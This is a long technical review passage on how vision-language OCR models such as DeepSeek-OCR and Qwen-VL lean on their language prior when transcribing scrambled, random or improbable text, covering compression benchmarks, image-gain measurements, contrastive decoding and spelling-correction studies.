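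On normal text, the language prior can turn that partial evidence into whole words. A decoder that recovers "a_rea_y" can hardly output anything but "already", though it would be unlikely to produce the word from context alone and could not be certain of it from the letters alone. The 68 points that Tiny mode lost on random strings therefore measure how much it needed both sources together, not the share of words it would get right without the page image.

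Random strings are also harder to read for other reasons. They mix capitals and small letters, and pairs such as *C* and *c* or *W* and *w* differ mainly in size, which is hard to judge on a shrunken page. They contain more long words than English does, and a longer word is more likely to include a mistake. They also take more text tokens, so the true compression is higher than on the original page. Swapping letters within normal words avoids most of these problems, and its results support the narrower conclusion that, with few visual tokens, the model gets most of the words that depart from expected spelling wrong.

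### Other systems on the same pages

Liang and colleagues ran eleven other models on the clean text and the random strings. The token counts below come from Wei and colleagues, who averaged them over a different set of documents, so they show only the general scale.

| System | Visual tokens per page | Clean text | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, Tiny | 64 | 88.0% | 19.8% |
| Nougat | 2,352 | 96.8% | 37.9% |
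| HunyuanOCR | not given | 97.8% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Small | 100 | 95.2% | 42.1% |
| dots.ocr | 3,949 | 97.4% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 3,949 | 98.1% | 46.9% |
| SmolDocling | 392 | 94.3% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 3,949 | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| GOT-OCR | 256 | 98.0% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Base | 256 | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| MonkeyOCR 1.2B | not given | 96.6% | 71.6% |
| MonkeyOCR 3B | not given | 97.4% | 80.0% |
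| PaddleOCR-v5 | none | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| MinerU | not given | 8.9% | 3.7% |

More visual tokens helped DeepSeek-OCR, but they don't explain the differences between systems. Qwen2.5-VL 7B normally uses about fifteen times as many tokens as DeepSeek-OCR's Base mode, yet it read fewer of the random strings. Liang and colleagues left Base mode out of their comparison, although it did better on random strings than eight of the eleven other models.

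PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional pipeline, lost only 4.9 points, which shows that the strings were legible in the full-size image. Tiny mode received a much smaller image, so the difference between their results reflects resolution as well as the type of system. MinerU, the only other pipeline in the comparison, failed even on normal text because it treated the whole page as a single text box. The evidence here that pipelines are more robust therefore comes from only one working system, though the results on Greek, Arabic and FaithC4 also support this claim.

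The classification is also uncertain, because Liang and colleagues count MonkeyOCR as an end-to-end model while Wei and colleagues list it as a pipeline. MonkeyOCR's larger version lost 17 points, far less than the 40 to 60 that Liang and colleagues give for end-to-end models in general.

### Unstable pages and a copied column

Results on long pages are erratic, which the averages don't show. On the longest pages, with 2,400 to 2,500 text tokens, absurd words seemed to *raise* precision in Small mode from 14% to 64%. On pages of 1,700 to 1,800 tokens, they lowered it in Base mode from 94% to 43%. Wei and colleagues counted 100 Fox pages with 600 to 1,300 tokens, which leaves only about twelve longer pages for six length groups. A single page that sends the model into a loop could cause swings this large.

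These pages hardly affect the main pattern. When the shorter groups are weighted by the page counts that Wei and colleagues published, absurd words cause losses of 10.7 points in Tiny mode, 3.3 in Small and 0.1 in Base.

The shuffled-word results contain a more definite mistake. The results for 5% and 10% of words shuffled are identical in every length group, yet their averages differ. In Small mode, the 5% average of 91.2% is higher than twelve of the thirteen group results. The group results fit the 10% average, so someone probably copied them into the wrong table. Liang and colleagues posted a second version on 8 January 2026, one day after the first, but did not correct the error.

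Two of their other experiments provide little evidence about compression. The model scored about 20% on multiple-choice questions when it answered from page images, close to chance for four options. But it scored only 27.7% when it received the text itself, so it could barely answer such questions at all. Wei and colleagues had noted that the model had no training as a chatbot.

In the other experiment, Liang and colleagues rendered increasingly long stories as images. The output collapsed completely by about 8,500 text tokens in Tiny, Base and Large modes, and by 10,500 in Small mode. They attribute this to the amount of text an image can hold. But Large mode has more than six times as many visual tokens as Tiny, so it should have reached such a limit much later. Wei and colleagues trained the model on sequences of 8,192 tokens, and the decoder may simply fail beyond that length.

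The earlier errors in this experiment are more informative. At 2,500 tokens in Base mode, a compression of almost tenfold, the model reproduced the opening of one story nearly perfectly, but it changed "Xingfu Road" to "Yingxiu Road" and made the bookstore second-hand. At 3,000 tokens, it invented half a sentence about the growth of the Internet.

### Splitting a score into three parts

In March 2026, Gao and colleagues used ZeroSense, their benchmark of improbable words, to estimate how much of DeepSeek-OCR's performance comes from its prior. They write the score as

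score ≈ prior + raw recognition × preserved text

Raw recognition is the model's ability to extract characters without help from context. Preserved text is the share of the text that survives compression, which is the quantity they want to find. They assume that the prior contributes nothing on pages of improbable words, so its contribution to a normal page is

prior = score on the original pages − score on the improbable pages

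The table gives character-level precision on pages in the style of Fox and of OmniDocBench, a benchmark with more varied documents.

| Compression | Fox, original | Fox, improbable | Fox, prior | Omni, original | Omni, improbable | Omni, prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5-fold | 95.5% | 71.7% | 23.8 | 77.4% | 40.4% | 37.0 |
| 10-fold | 93.4% | 51.9% | 41.5 | 75.7% | 30.4% | 45.3 |
| 12.5-fold | 90.6% | 36.6% | 54.0 | 67.2% | 23.3% | 43.9 |
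| 15-fold | 83.0% | 19.5% | 63.5 | 56.8% | 14.6% | 42.2 |
| 17.5-fold | 81.3% | 13.3% | 67.0 | 42.4% | 10.7% | 31.7 |

On the Fox pages, the estimated prior rises from 23.8 to 67 points, though subtracting the published scores gives 68 rather than 67. These values are percentage points, although Gao and colleagues describe them as percentages of the prediction. As a share of the score, the prior would rise from about 25% to more than 80%.

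The two Fox scores diverge so much that the general finding is hard to dispute. At 17.5-fold compression, the model gets 81% of the characters right on ordinary pages but only 13% on improbable ones. The formula's split of the score between the prior and the visual evidence is more doubtful, because it adds the two as though each worked alone. If the prior supplied 67 points by itself, the model should get about two thirds of a page's characters right without seeing the page.

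The Omni results show why simple addition fails. The estimated prior grows at first, then falls to 31.7 points at the highest compression. Gao and colleagues explain that many of these pages are so dense that the model can barely recognise anything, and context can't correct what is left. The prior therefore helps only if the model can recognise enough letters in the image. The prior also makes improbable words harder to read, and the subtraction counts this extra difficulty as part of the prior's contribution to normal pages.

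### Recomputing the preserved text

To separate raw recognition from preserved text, Gao and colleagues scored the model on sample pages that people had checked for complete legibility. They assumed that raw recognition declines linearly as compression increases. The published values fall by nearly the same amount at each step, about 7.5 points on Fox (from 76.1% to 46%) and about 5.5 points on Omni (from 39.5% to 17.4%). Values this regular seem to have been read off a fitted line, so they aren't evidence that the decline is linear.

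Dividing the score on improbable pages by raw recognition should give the share of text preserved. For Omni at 7.5-fold compression, this is 40.4 divided by 39.5, or 102%, which would mean that the compressed page preserved more text than it originally had. Gao and colleagues report 97.1%. At 17.5-fold, the same calculation gives 61.5%, but they report 55.7%. Their formula does not reproduce their table, though they may have averaged the ratios differently.

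The reported scores for the original Omni pages also differ between tables. One table gives 89.2% at 7.5-fold compression and 67.4% at 17.5-fold, while the other gives 77.4% and 42.4%. With the higher scores, the estimated prior on Omni would grow from about 49 points to 57 over the whole range instead of shrinking from 37 to 32. The Fox scores agree in both tables, so the estimates for Fox are more reliable.

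### The same words in a different order

Gao and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment that doesn't depend on the formula, using the pages on which they had already swapped whole words. They made five shuffled versions of each page and compared the model's precision on these with its precision on the originals.

| Compression | Original order | Shuffled | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 97.4% | 97.4% | 0.0 |
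| 5-fold | 97.0% | 96.2% | 0.8 |
| 7.5-fold | 95.6% | 92.5% | 3.1 |
| 10-fold | 92.8% | 86.3% | 6.5 |
| 12.5-fold | 88.0% | 77.6% | 10.4 |
| 15-fold | 80.8% | 66.1% | 14.7 |
| 17.5-fold | 70.5% | 51.9% | 18.6 |

Gao and colleagues treat this as a preliminary test and say that even the largest loss is too small for their purpose. But the experiment has an advantage over ZeroSense. Its two versions contain the same words in nearly the same print, so differences in spelling, letter case or word length can't explain the loss. The versions differ in how well each word fits the ones before it.

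With ample visual tokens, word order made no difference, which agrees with the very small effect that Karamolegkou and colleagues found in Greek and Arabic. As compression increased, the model depended more on normal word order, as one would expect when the evidence from the image weakens.

### Fewer tokens or a smaller image

DeepSeek-OCR's modes vary image resolution along with the number of visual tokens. Tiny mode has a quarter as many tokens and a quarter as many pixels as Base mode. A page of 900 text tokens contains about 4,000 characters, so in Tiny mode each character and the space around it get about 65 pixels, roughly an eight-by-eight square. Base mode gives each character nearly three times as many pixels, after accounting for the blank padding around an A4 page. Small letters may therefore blur in Tiny mode before the encoder produces any tokens.

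Lee, Yang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Optical Context Compression Is Just (Bad) Autoencoding*, call this a double penalty. They argue that any encoder of this kind has it, because image size determines the number of tokens. An encoder could cover more pixels with each token, but each token would then have to hold more detail.

To find out how much the image contributes to the loss, they trained encoders that compress text directly and gave them the same decoder. Each system had to reproduce 1,000-token passages from Wikipedia. An encoder that passed the text tokens through several trained layers did better than the visual route at every compression ratio, with at most a quarter as many parameters. Even averaging neighbouring text tokens, with almost no training, did about as well as the visual route at moderate compression.

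The decoder's prior was available to all these systems, so it cannot explain the difference between them. A small number of vectors may also be enough to hold the text. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 129,000 takes about 17 bits, so 1,000 tokens need at most 17,000 bits. Tiny mode's 64 visual tokens contain 1,280 numbers each, or about 82,000 in total. They have room for the text, but the encoder first has to recover it from a small picture.

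A separate experiment could better distinguish the effect of fewer tokens from the effect of lost pixels. Researchers could enlarge a Tiny image to Base size, which would raise the number of tokens without adding detail. If the model still restored most of the altered words, the lost pixels would be responsible.

Training also affects how much detail reaches the decoder. *MonkeyOCRv2* compared accuracy on coherent text and on scrambled characters, and found that the gap widened at low resolution. Training the encoder to reconstruct the page image narrowed the gap and helped most at low resolution.

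### Whether details survive compression

Someone storing a conversation as images mainly needs to know whether facts can still be found in it. Lee, Yang and Berg-Kirkpatrick used a language model to help write nearly 9,800 questions, each about a name, date or other detail that the model could not guess without the passage. At about fourfold compression, the right answers had an average log-probability of −1.75 when the model saw the passage as images, compared with −1.07 when it saw the full text and −2.60 when it saw only the end of the text, cut to the same number of tokens as the images.

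The visual tokens more than doubled the typical probability of the right answer compared with cutting off the text, and they still about doubled it at ninefold compression. This is good evidence that the tokens do more than prompt the decoder to guess. However, the best direct text encoder did better at every compression ratio.

Computer code is a harder case, which Liang and colleagues did not test. *On the Effectiveness of Context Compression for Repository-Level Tasks* (2026) measured how well models could recover 100 code files, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for matching short sequences. Recovery from images scored 63.5 at twofold compression, 22.8 at fourfold and 4.6 at eightfold. A method that compressed the code directly into vectors scored 67.0 at eightfold. The two methods used different encoders, so the figures don't isolate the effect of using images, but they show how much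 results for other text can differ from those for English prose.

General-purpose models also tolerate much less compression than DeepSeek-OCR. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (2026) reports that Qwen and Kimi-K3 fall to 90% word recall at only about threefold compression. The paper also reports that a page can be readable but still harder to use than text. On questions about 115 long articles, Kimi-K3 scored 92.4% from images and 94.8% from text, and its answers from images were about twice as long. When it first transcribed the images and then answered from its transcription, it scored 94.7% and its answers returned to normal length, so most of the facts it needed must have been recoverable from the images.

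Developers of direct text compression see such weaknesses as an argument for their own methods. *Context Cascade Compression* (2025) reports much better reconstruction than DeepSeek-OCR with the same 64 or 100 vectors. But it follows DeepSeek-OCR in testing on ordinary documents, so its decoder could also be filling in predictable words. Altered text would be just as useful for checking this method.

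*Visual Text Compression as Measure Transport*, a 2026 paper on when to use images in place of text, responds to the criticism. It accepts that accurate OCR does not guarantee reliable reasoning, so it gives a higher penalty to tasks that depend on exact words or numbers, and a routing rule then uses text instead of images for those tasks. *RAGOCR* (2026) keeps the images but varies how strongly it compresses each passage according to its relevance to a question. Both methods can choose how to present the text only once the task is known. A stored conversation is more difficult, because nobody knows at the time of storage whether a later question will be about the name of a road.

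## Measuring and changing a model's dependence on the image

A transcription alone doesn't show whether a model misread an altered word or encoded its letters correctly but output a more likely word. Researchers have therefore compared the probabilities a model computes with and without the image, examined its internal layers, and tried to make it depend more on the image.

### How much the image adds to a token

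Karamolegkou and colleagues ran each model over its own transcription twice, once with the page image and once with the same prompt but no image. At every step they gave the decoder the text it had already written and recorded the probability of the token that came next. The image gain of a token is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

image gain = log p(token | image, prompt) − log p(token | prompt)

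Both probabilities also depend on the preceding tokens. A gain of zero means the image made no difference, and a negative gain means it made the token less likely. With natural logarithms, a gain of 0.69 means the image doubled the token's probability.

Suppose a page reads "the prbolem was" and a model writes "the problem was". The probabilities below are invented.

| Token written | Probability with image | Probability without image | Image gain |
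|---|---|---|---|
| problem | 0.80 | 0.002 | log 400 ≈ 6.0 |
| was | 0.99 | 0.30 | log 3.3 ≈ 1.2 |

The model repaired "problem" and copied "was" faithfully, yet "problem" has five times the gain. Without the image, hundreds of nouns could follow "the", and even the scrambled letters point clearly to "problem". But "was" is already likely after "the problem", so its gain could have been at most 1.2, even if the image had made the model completely certain.

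A model may therefore have read the text even when the gain is low, or repaired it even when the gain is high. Most correct tokens are easy to predict, so Karamolegkou and colleagues compared different kinds of error with one another rather than with correct text.

### Similar errors with different gains

These measurements used scans of real books, not the altered pages, so the results concern ordinary transcription errors. The study did not measure gains on altered words. It covers three models that share the Qwen-VL design, because the other two could not be validly run without the image.

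The table gives the median gain for correct tokens and three kinds of error. In a small visual confusion, the model wrote the right letter with the wrong accent or in a variant form. In a whole-word substitution, it wrote a different word in the same script.

| Model and language | Correct | Small visual confusion | Whole-word substitution | Latin letters in place of the script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
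| Qwen3-VL-2B, Greek | 1.12 | 1.88 | 2.04 | 4.10 |
| olmOCR-2-7B, Greek | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.17 | 5.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Greek | 0.45 | 1.30 | 1.97 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, Arabic | 3.88 | 2.31 | 1.48 | 0.19 |
| olmOCR-2-7B, Arabic | 4.43 | 4.44 | 3.53 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Arabic | 4.12 | 3.46 | 2.50 | 1.41 |

When olmOCR-2-7B substituted whole words in Greek, the median gain was only 0.17, so the image typically made the wrong word less than a fifth more likely. Karamolegkou and colleagues also compared errors from the same page, and found that the gain was 0.31 lower for whole-word substitutions than for small visual confusions. For Qwen3-VL-8B it was 0.68 higher, and for Qwen3-VL-2B it was 0.10 higher, which could easily be chance.

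An editor who saw only the transcriptions would find much the same kind of mistake in all of them, one real Greek word in place of another, but the causes can differ. olmOCR-2-7B would often have written its wrong word without seeing the page, whereas something on the page, perhaps a worn letter that resembled another, led Qwen3-VL-8B to its wrong word.

The olmOCR-2-7B result is the less certain of the two. Its p-value is 0.031, and if it is uncorrected, a Holm correction for three models would raise it to about 0.06. The comparison group is also imperfect, since some accent errors may be guesses. In addition, Greek words usually take several tokens. Once a model has written the start of a wrong word, the word's spelling largely determines the rest, so the later tokens have lower gain even if the model misread the first letters.

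In Arabic, whole-word substitutions had the lower median gain in all three models, so the split between models did not recur, and Karamolegkou and colleagues treat that split as a finding about Greek only. The results for Latin letters differ more sharply between the two languages. Many Greek capitals look like Latin ones, and the high gains in Greek suggest that the models confused the two. Arabic letters hardly resemble Latin ones, and in Arabic the image contributed almost nothing to the error in two of the models, though it made the error about four times more likely in Qwen3-VL-8B.

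### What removing the image disturbs

The run without the image is meant to measure the model's language prior. Shin (2026), in *BTS*, a study of how vision-language models answer questions about photographs, points out that this run is only a stand-in. The true prior would be an average over all the images the model might have received. If a model is told to transcribe a page that isn't there, its most likely reply might be to ask for the page.

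The text already written makes a normal continuation more likely, but the amount of text varies. Karamolegkou and colleagues gave the models whole Greek pages, averaging about 190 words, but single Arabic lines of about ten words. The next Arabic word is hard to predict from so little text without the image. That could explain why correct Arabic tokens have gains near 4 and correct Greek tokens mostly below 1, though Karamolegkou and colleagues advise against interpreting this difference.

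The same problem affects a more general measure. *Not All Tokens See Equally*, a 2026 paper on training VLMs, averages the gain over every token the model could have written, weighting each token by its probability with the image. The paper equates this average with the information that the image supplies about the next token, but the two are exactly equal only if the image-free probabilities are the true average over images.

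Another option is to keep the image but cover it with heavy noise, as *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) does. The model then receives its usual kind of input, but a trace of the picture remains, so the result is not a pure measure of the prior either.

Image gain can still be useful. Shin used the same log-ratio to detect wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about which objects a photograph shows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.78 to 0.81 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. It would be much worse at detecting errors in the Greek transcriptions, where correct tokens usually had lower gains than wrong ones. A yes-or-no question has only two likely answers, whereas the tokens on a page range from almost certain to almost unpredictable.

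### Inside one model

Lee and colleagues used their highlighted-word test to look for the layers of Qwen3-VL-4B where repair begins. They tested one randomly chosen word in each of 500 English documents, both unaltered and with each of their three alterations.

They made two measurements as the model prepared its first output token. The first was the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for the original page and the altered page, taken at the last token of the prompt. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The second was attention, the weight that the model puts on each part of its input, measured on the image patches that contain the highlighted word. The table gives this attention as a multiple of its value for the unaltered word.

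| Measurement | Scrambled | Look-alikes | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, layer 12 | 0.9998 | 0.9997 | 0.9994 |
| Similarity, layer 24 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Similarity, layer 35 (last) | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Attention, layer 4 | 2.14× | 1.69× | 1.28× |
| Attention, layer 12 | 0.79× | 0.47× | 0.45× |
| Attention, layer 32 | 1.93× | 1.68× | 1.13× |

The vectors stay almost identical through layer 12 and then diverge, most of all for random letters. Attention to an altered word is higher in the early and late layers and lower in between. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model detects the alteration but still corrects the word.

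The averages don't establish this, because the model restored only about 5% of the scrambled words, and average attention could rise even if those words received less of it. To see how the restored words differed from the rest, Lee and colleagues divided the scrambled words into four equal groups by their similarity at layer 35. The last column below is recalculated from their counts.

| Group | Average similarity | Average attention to the word | Words restored | Share of the group |
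|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least similar | 0.34 | 0.012% | 0 | 0% |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.012% | 0 | 0% |
| Third | 0.55 | 0.011% | 1 | 1% |
| Most similar | 0.73 | 0.009% | 19 | 19% |

Lee and colleagues give a repair rate of 4.66% for the group of words whose final vectors stayed closest to the originals after scrambling, but that is the group's 19 repairs as a share of all the scrambled words. Their breakdown by word length covers 409 words, so each group has about 102, and the repair rate within this group is about 19%.

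The average similarity of 0.60 for scrambled words also seems too high, since the four groups average about 0.52. Including the other 91 words in the higher figure would explain the gap, because most of them were presumably too short to scramble and would have similarities close to 1.

Attention was slightly lower in the group with nearly all the repairs. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) reports a related pattern in photographs, where layers that attend more strongly to text are less prone to plausible misreadings. That study compares layers, not words, but neither result suggests that models repair the words they attend to most.

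All twenty repairs were to words of four to seven letters. The model repaired between 8% and 10% of words at each length from four to six letters, 3% of seven-letter words, and none of the 138 longer words. Lee and colleagues describe a sharp cutoff between seven and eight letters. But the model repaired only seven six-letter words and two seven-letter words, so a gradual decline would fit the data almost as well.

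### Why similarity may not cause repair

Lee and colleagues write that similarity controls whether the model repairs a word. But they measured similarity in the last layer, at the position from which the model predicts its first output token. If the model is about to write "problem" for both versions of a page, its vectors for the two versions should be similar because they lead to the same answer. The similarity could therefore result from the repair rather than cause it.

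The start of the word can also raise the similarity. Scrambling keeps the first letter of most words, so a faithful copy often begins with the same token as the original. This may be why about four fifths of the words in the most similar group were not repaired. Word length complicates the result too. Scrambling moves fewer letters in a short word, which might raise both its similarity and its chance of repair.

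Researchers could separate these explanations by taking the vector at an earlier layer from the original page, inserting it while the model processes the altered page, and checking whether the model then repairs words it would otherwise copy. They could also compare words of equal length with the same number of displaced letters. The probe detects repair in one model's last layer, but without such a test it can't show where repair begins.

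### Telling the model not to correct

If a model encodes the altered letters but generates a more likely word, an instruction might be enough to change its output. The image encoder processes the page the same way regardless of the prompt, so any improvement must come from the decoder.

Lee and colleagues added a warning that the document might contain typos or scrambled words, with the instruction "do not correct or fix any words". The table gives word error rates, calculated by adding the published increases to the error rate on clean pages.

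| Model and prompt | Clean pages | Scrambled | Look-alikes | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, normal | 0.29% | 2.33% | 2.34% | 1.98% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no correction | 0.66% | 1.73% | 1.99% | 1.79% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, normal | 0.25% | 1.73% | 1.88% | 0.99% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no correction | 0.34% | 1.38% | 1.44% | 0.84% |

For Qwen3-VL-4B, the instruction roughly halved the extra error caused by scrambling, from 2.04 points to 1.07. Part of that drop came from a rise in the error on clean pages, which more than doubled, and the total error on scrambled pages fell by only a quarter. With the instruction, the model would make about four fewer mistakes on a 600-word page if some of the words were scrambled, but about two more if none were. An archive with few misprints might therefore lose accuracy by using the instruction.

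The result suggests that some of the altered letters reached the decoder, as Kawakatsu and Ishiyama found for handwritten digits. However, the instruction may have affected more than repair, because errors also decreased on pages of random strings, which have no original wording to restore.

Small changes in the prompt format may matter as much as the instruction itself. When Lee and colleagues also switched on Qwen3-VL-4B's reasoning mode, its error on clean pages returned to 0.29% and its total error on scrambled pages fell to 1.50%. The model wrote no reasoning, so deliberation can't explain the improvement. The instruction also has limits on harder material. Karamolegkou and colleagues told the Qwen models to transcribe Greek and Arabic pages exactly as they appeared, but the models still made many more errors once the letters no longer formed words.

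### Subtracting what the model expects

Contrastive decoding changes the output probabilities directly. At each step the model makes one prediction with the page and another with little or no visual information, and the method favours tokens that do better in the first than in the second. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested two versions from 2024. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) compares the clean image with a noisy copy:

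adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with clean image − α × score with noisy image

M3ID removes the image altogether and increases the strength of the correction as the output grows:

adjusted score = (1 + w) × score with image − w × score without image

They set α to 1 for VCD. For M3ID, *w* starts near zero and reaches its maximum of 0.5 after about 20 tokens. The scores are the model's raw outputs before it converts them into probabilities, and they differ from log-probabilities only by a constant that is the same for every token. The M3ID formula therefore ranks tokens by

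log p(token | image, prompt) + w × image gain

Suppose the model gives "problem" a probability of 0.6 with the image and 0.01 without it, and gives "prbolem" 0.3 with the image and one in a million without it. (For simplicity, assume each string is one token.) Normal decoding would choose "problem". The gains are 4.1 for "problem" and 12.6 for "prbolem", so with *w* at 0.5 the adjusted scores are 1.5 and 5.1. The model therefore copies the misprint.

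The correction can also favour an unlikely token that the image barely supports, because dividing by a tiny probability produces a large gain. VCD limits this by considering only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. As Shin shows, no setting of α can then bring back a token below that threshold. So if a model gives the repair 95% and the printed spelling 4%, VCD will still produce the repair. The methods can only strengthen a model's existing use of the image, so they do nothing when the image makes no difference to the prediction, as *CRoPS* (2026), a paper on reducing false image descriptions, shows for M3ID.

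The table gives the change in median character error rate on the real scans, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change significant at the 5% level before any correction for the number of tests.

| Model | VCD, Greek | M3ID, Greek | VCD, Arabic | M3ID, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.25 | −1.06* | −2.95* | +7.76* |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.13 | −1.73* | −0.50* | +2.91* |
| olmOCR-2-7B | +1.31* | +2.30 | +0.55 | not reported |

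M3ID helped both Qwen models in Greek and harmed them in Arabic. VCD helped them in Arabic and made no clear difference in Greek. This suggests that excessive reliance on the prior is not the main cause of error everywhere. If it were, both methods should have helped in both languages.

The results also fit poorly with the image gains in Greek. olmOCR-2-7B's whole-word errors depended little on the image, so it should have benefited most from M3ID, but its transcription improved on 33 pages and got worse on 51. Qwen3-VL-8B, whose whole-word errors already depended on the image, improved on 59 pages and got worse on 30. Either low image gain is a poor guide to which errors a stronger image signal can fix, or M3ID disrupts too much of the rest of the transcription.

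The difference between pages and lines may explain part of the reversal. An Arabic line gives the image-free run very little text, so that run may estimate the prior badly, and subtracting a bad estimate could push the model away from correct tokens. VCD keeps an image in both runs and might avoid this problem. Repeating the experiment with the Greek pages cut into lines would test this explanation.

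Shin found a similar divergence on questions about photographs. On the hardest set, subtracting the prediction made without the image raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 83.6% to 84.5%, while subtracting the prediction made from a noisy image lowered it to 80.7%. Only 19 of the 54 answers that changed with the image-free method also changed with the noisy one, so the two methods don't subtract the same thing. When the model described pictures in full, however, subtracting the image-free prediction increased the share of mentioned objects that were not there.

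### Limiting the alphabet and correcting without the page

Karamolegkou and colleagues also restricted the VLMs to a fixed alphabet, like that of a traditional recogniser, by blocking every token that contained characters from another script. In Greek, this raised the median character error rate of all five models by 12 to 75 points. In Arabic, it raised DeepSeek-OCR's rate by 79 points but changed the other four models' rates by less than 0.2 points.

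The mask left Qwen3-VL-2B with 769 usable tokens in Greek and 4,197 in Arabic, so the model had far fewer pieces from which to build Greek words. The token count isn't the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-OCR kept 3,426 Arabic tokens and still failed. Restricting the alphabet is evidently not enough to make a VLM behave like a traditional recogniser.

Qwen3-VL-8B also rewrote each finished transcription without seeing the page. In Greek, this significantly improved the transcriptions from four of the seven systems, and Tesseract's median error fell most, by 0.9 points. In Arabic, it made the transcriptions from six of the seven worse, including Kraken's, whose median error rose by 4.5 points.

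The Greek result affects how to interpret the other interventions. A corrector with no access to the image reduced Tesseract's error by almost as much as M3ID reduced Qwen3-VL-2B's. A lower error rate on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a method has made a model rely more on the page. Altered pages would be a better test, because a stronger prior raises the error on them. Karamolegkou and colleagues did not run these interventions on their altered pages.

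### Less reliance on the image in longer outputs

The GlitchText benchmark comes from a study of familiar passages, which a model may recite from memory instead of reading. *PAR* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that models relied less on the image as their output grew longer.

Even a careful reader would be expected to show part of such a decline, because each new word makes the next easier to predict and leaves the image less to add. Shin observed a similar trend in 50 picture descriptions, using a score that is high when the image hardly changes the prediction. For content words, the score rose from 0.34 over the first 25 tokens to 0.52 after the fiftieth. Shin warns that this doesn't show that the later words were more often wrong. If a word near the end of a page has been altered, however, a strong prediction from the preceding text makes that word harder to read correctly.

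In response, Yao and colleagues propose PAR, a method that requires no training. Its first component adds structured noise to the signals that encode each token's position in the sequence, which presumably makes a memorised passage harder to continue. The second looks for tokens that the model predicts too confidently from language and shifts attention back to the important parts of the image. They report that PAR reduces the character error rate by 12% and helps most with long outputs. Since PAR changes neither the image nor the model's weights, some of the missing detail must already have been available to the decoder.

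*HisDoc-OCR*, a system for historical Chinese documents, gives extra weight during training to the first occurrence of each character, when the model depends most on the image. Later occurrences are easier to predict from the text already generated.

### Accepting only stable transcriptions

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and withholds doubtful output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, had models read each picture of a word five times, once as it was and four times after a small shift, crop or change of scale. Their program discards outputs that are implausibly long for the picture. It then accepts the most common reading if at least three outputs remain, at least half of them agree exactly, and the others are not too different. Otherwise it passes the picture on, for example to a person.

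Across three models and two sets of word pictures, the program accepted 89% to 96% of the pictures. With GLM-OCR on one set, the mean character error rate fell from 6.3% for all outputs to 4.0% for the accepted ones. With LLaVA-Phi3 it fell from 110.5% to 8.4%, mostly because the program rejected runaway outputs. Using the model's own confidence to accept the same share of pictures left a mean error of 30.9%. The five readings took 4.5 times as long as a single reading.

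Agreement between readings is much better at catching unstable mistakes than consistent ones. Even after filtering, LLaVA-Phi3 read only 77% of the accepted words correctly. If a strong prior turns "prbolem" into "problem", it may do so in all five readings, and the program would accept the repair. Gong and colleagues tested short pictures of words, not altered text or whole pages, so their results don't show how many repairs the method would catch.

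### Why models that repair text can be poor spelling correctors

A model that changes misspelled words without being asked may still be poor at correcting them on request. In *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors*, Liang and Zhang (2025) collected photographs of signs, menus and labels with real mistakes and asked models to find and correct the mistakes. On a sample of 50, people fully corrected 41 and GPT-4o corrected 16.

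Some of the newest models do much better. On *ReViCo* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the benchmark with 1,229 images, Qwen3-VL-4B had an F1 score for corrected words of 22.4% and GPT-5.4 had 38.2%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 80.1% and Seed-2.0 reached 83.7%. In a comparison that did not include those last two models, people corrected 82 of 100 images and the best VLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, corrected 57.

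The task is harder than repairing a word like "prbolem" during transcription, which requires only a familiar word that resembles the printed one. Zhang and colleagues selected mistakes that a reader can resolve only from the scene. For example, one sign in a bakery asks customers to use the "tongues". Because "tongues" is spelled correctly, the model has to understand the situation to arrive at "tongs".

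Unprompted repair could also make a model worse at this task, because a model that reads a misspelled word as the correct one will report that the sign has no mistake. GPT-4o's results are compatible with this, since it was almost always right when it reported an error but missed about half of the images that had one. The same pattern would arise if it read the printed words correctly but didn't recognise that they were wrong.

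Two other results suggest that this second problem is the larger one. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-32B an accurate transcription instead of the photograph, it scored 27.3%, so it failed on most mistakes even with the exact letters. It scored 32.7% with the photograph, which also showed the scene. In the earlier study, Liang and Zhang had models write out all the text in the image before correcting it, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score rose from 33.1% to 45.0%. If the model had already repaired most of the mistakes while transcribing, the transcription would have contained few for it to correct.

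## Other reasons why error rises on altered text

When Karamolegkou and colleagues redistributed the letters of Greek and Arabic sentences, error rose more for all five VLMs than for Tesseract or Kraken. This difference alone doesn't show that the VLMs repaired the text, even if they contain a language model and the recognisers don't. Inferring repair assumes that recognisers are a neutral baseline and that only repair makes altered text harder for a VLM than for a recogniser, and there is evidence against both assumptions.

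### Unfamiliar strings are harder to write

A VLM's vocabulary usually has a single token for a common word such as "problem", but the model needs several tokens to write "prbolem". If a model picks the right token 99% of the time, whatever the word, it gets 99% of one-token words right but only 97% of three-token strings. Its error triples on the altered words, even though it never changes one back to the original. The real effect is probably larger, because fragments like these seldom follow one another in ordinary text.

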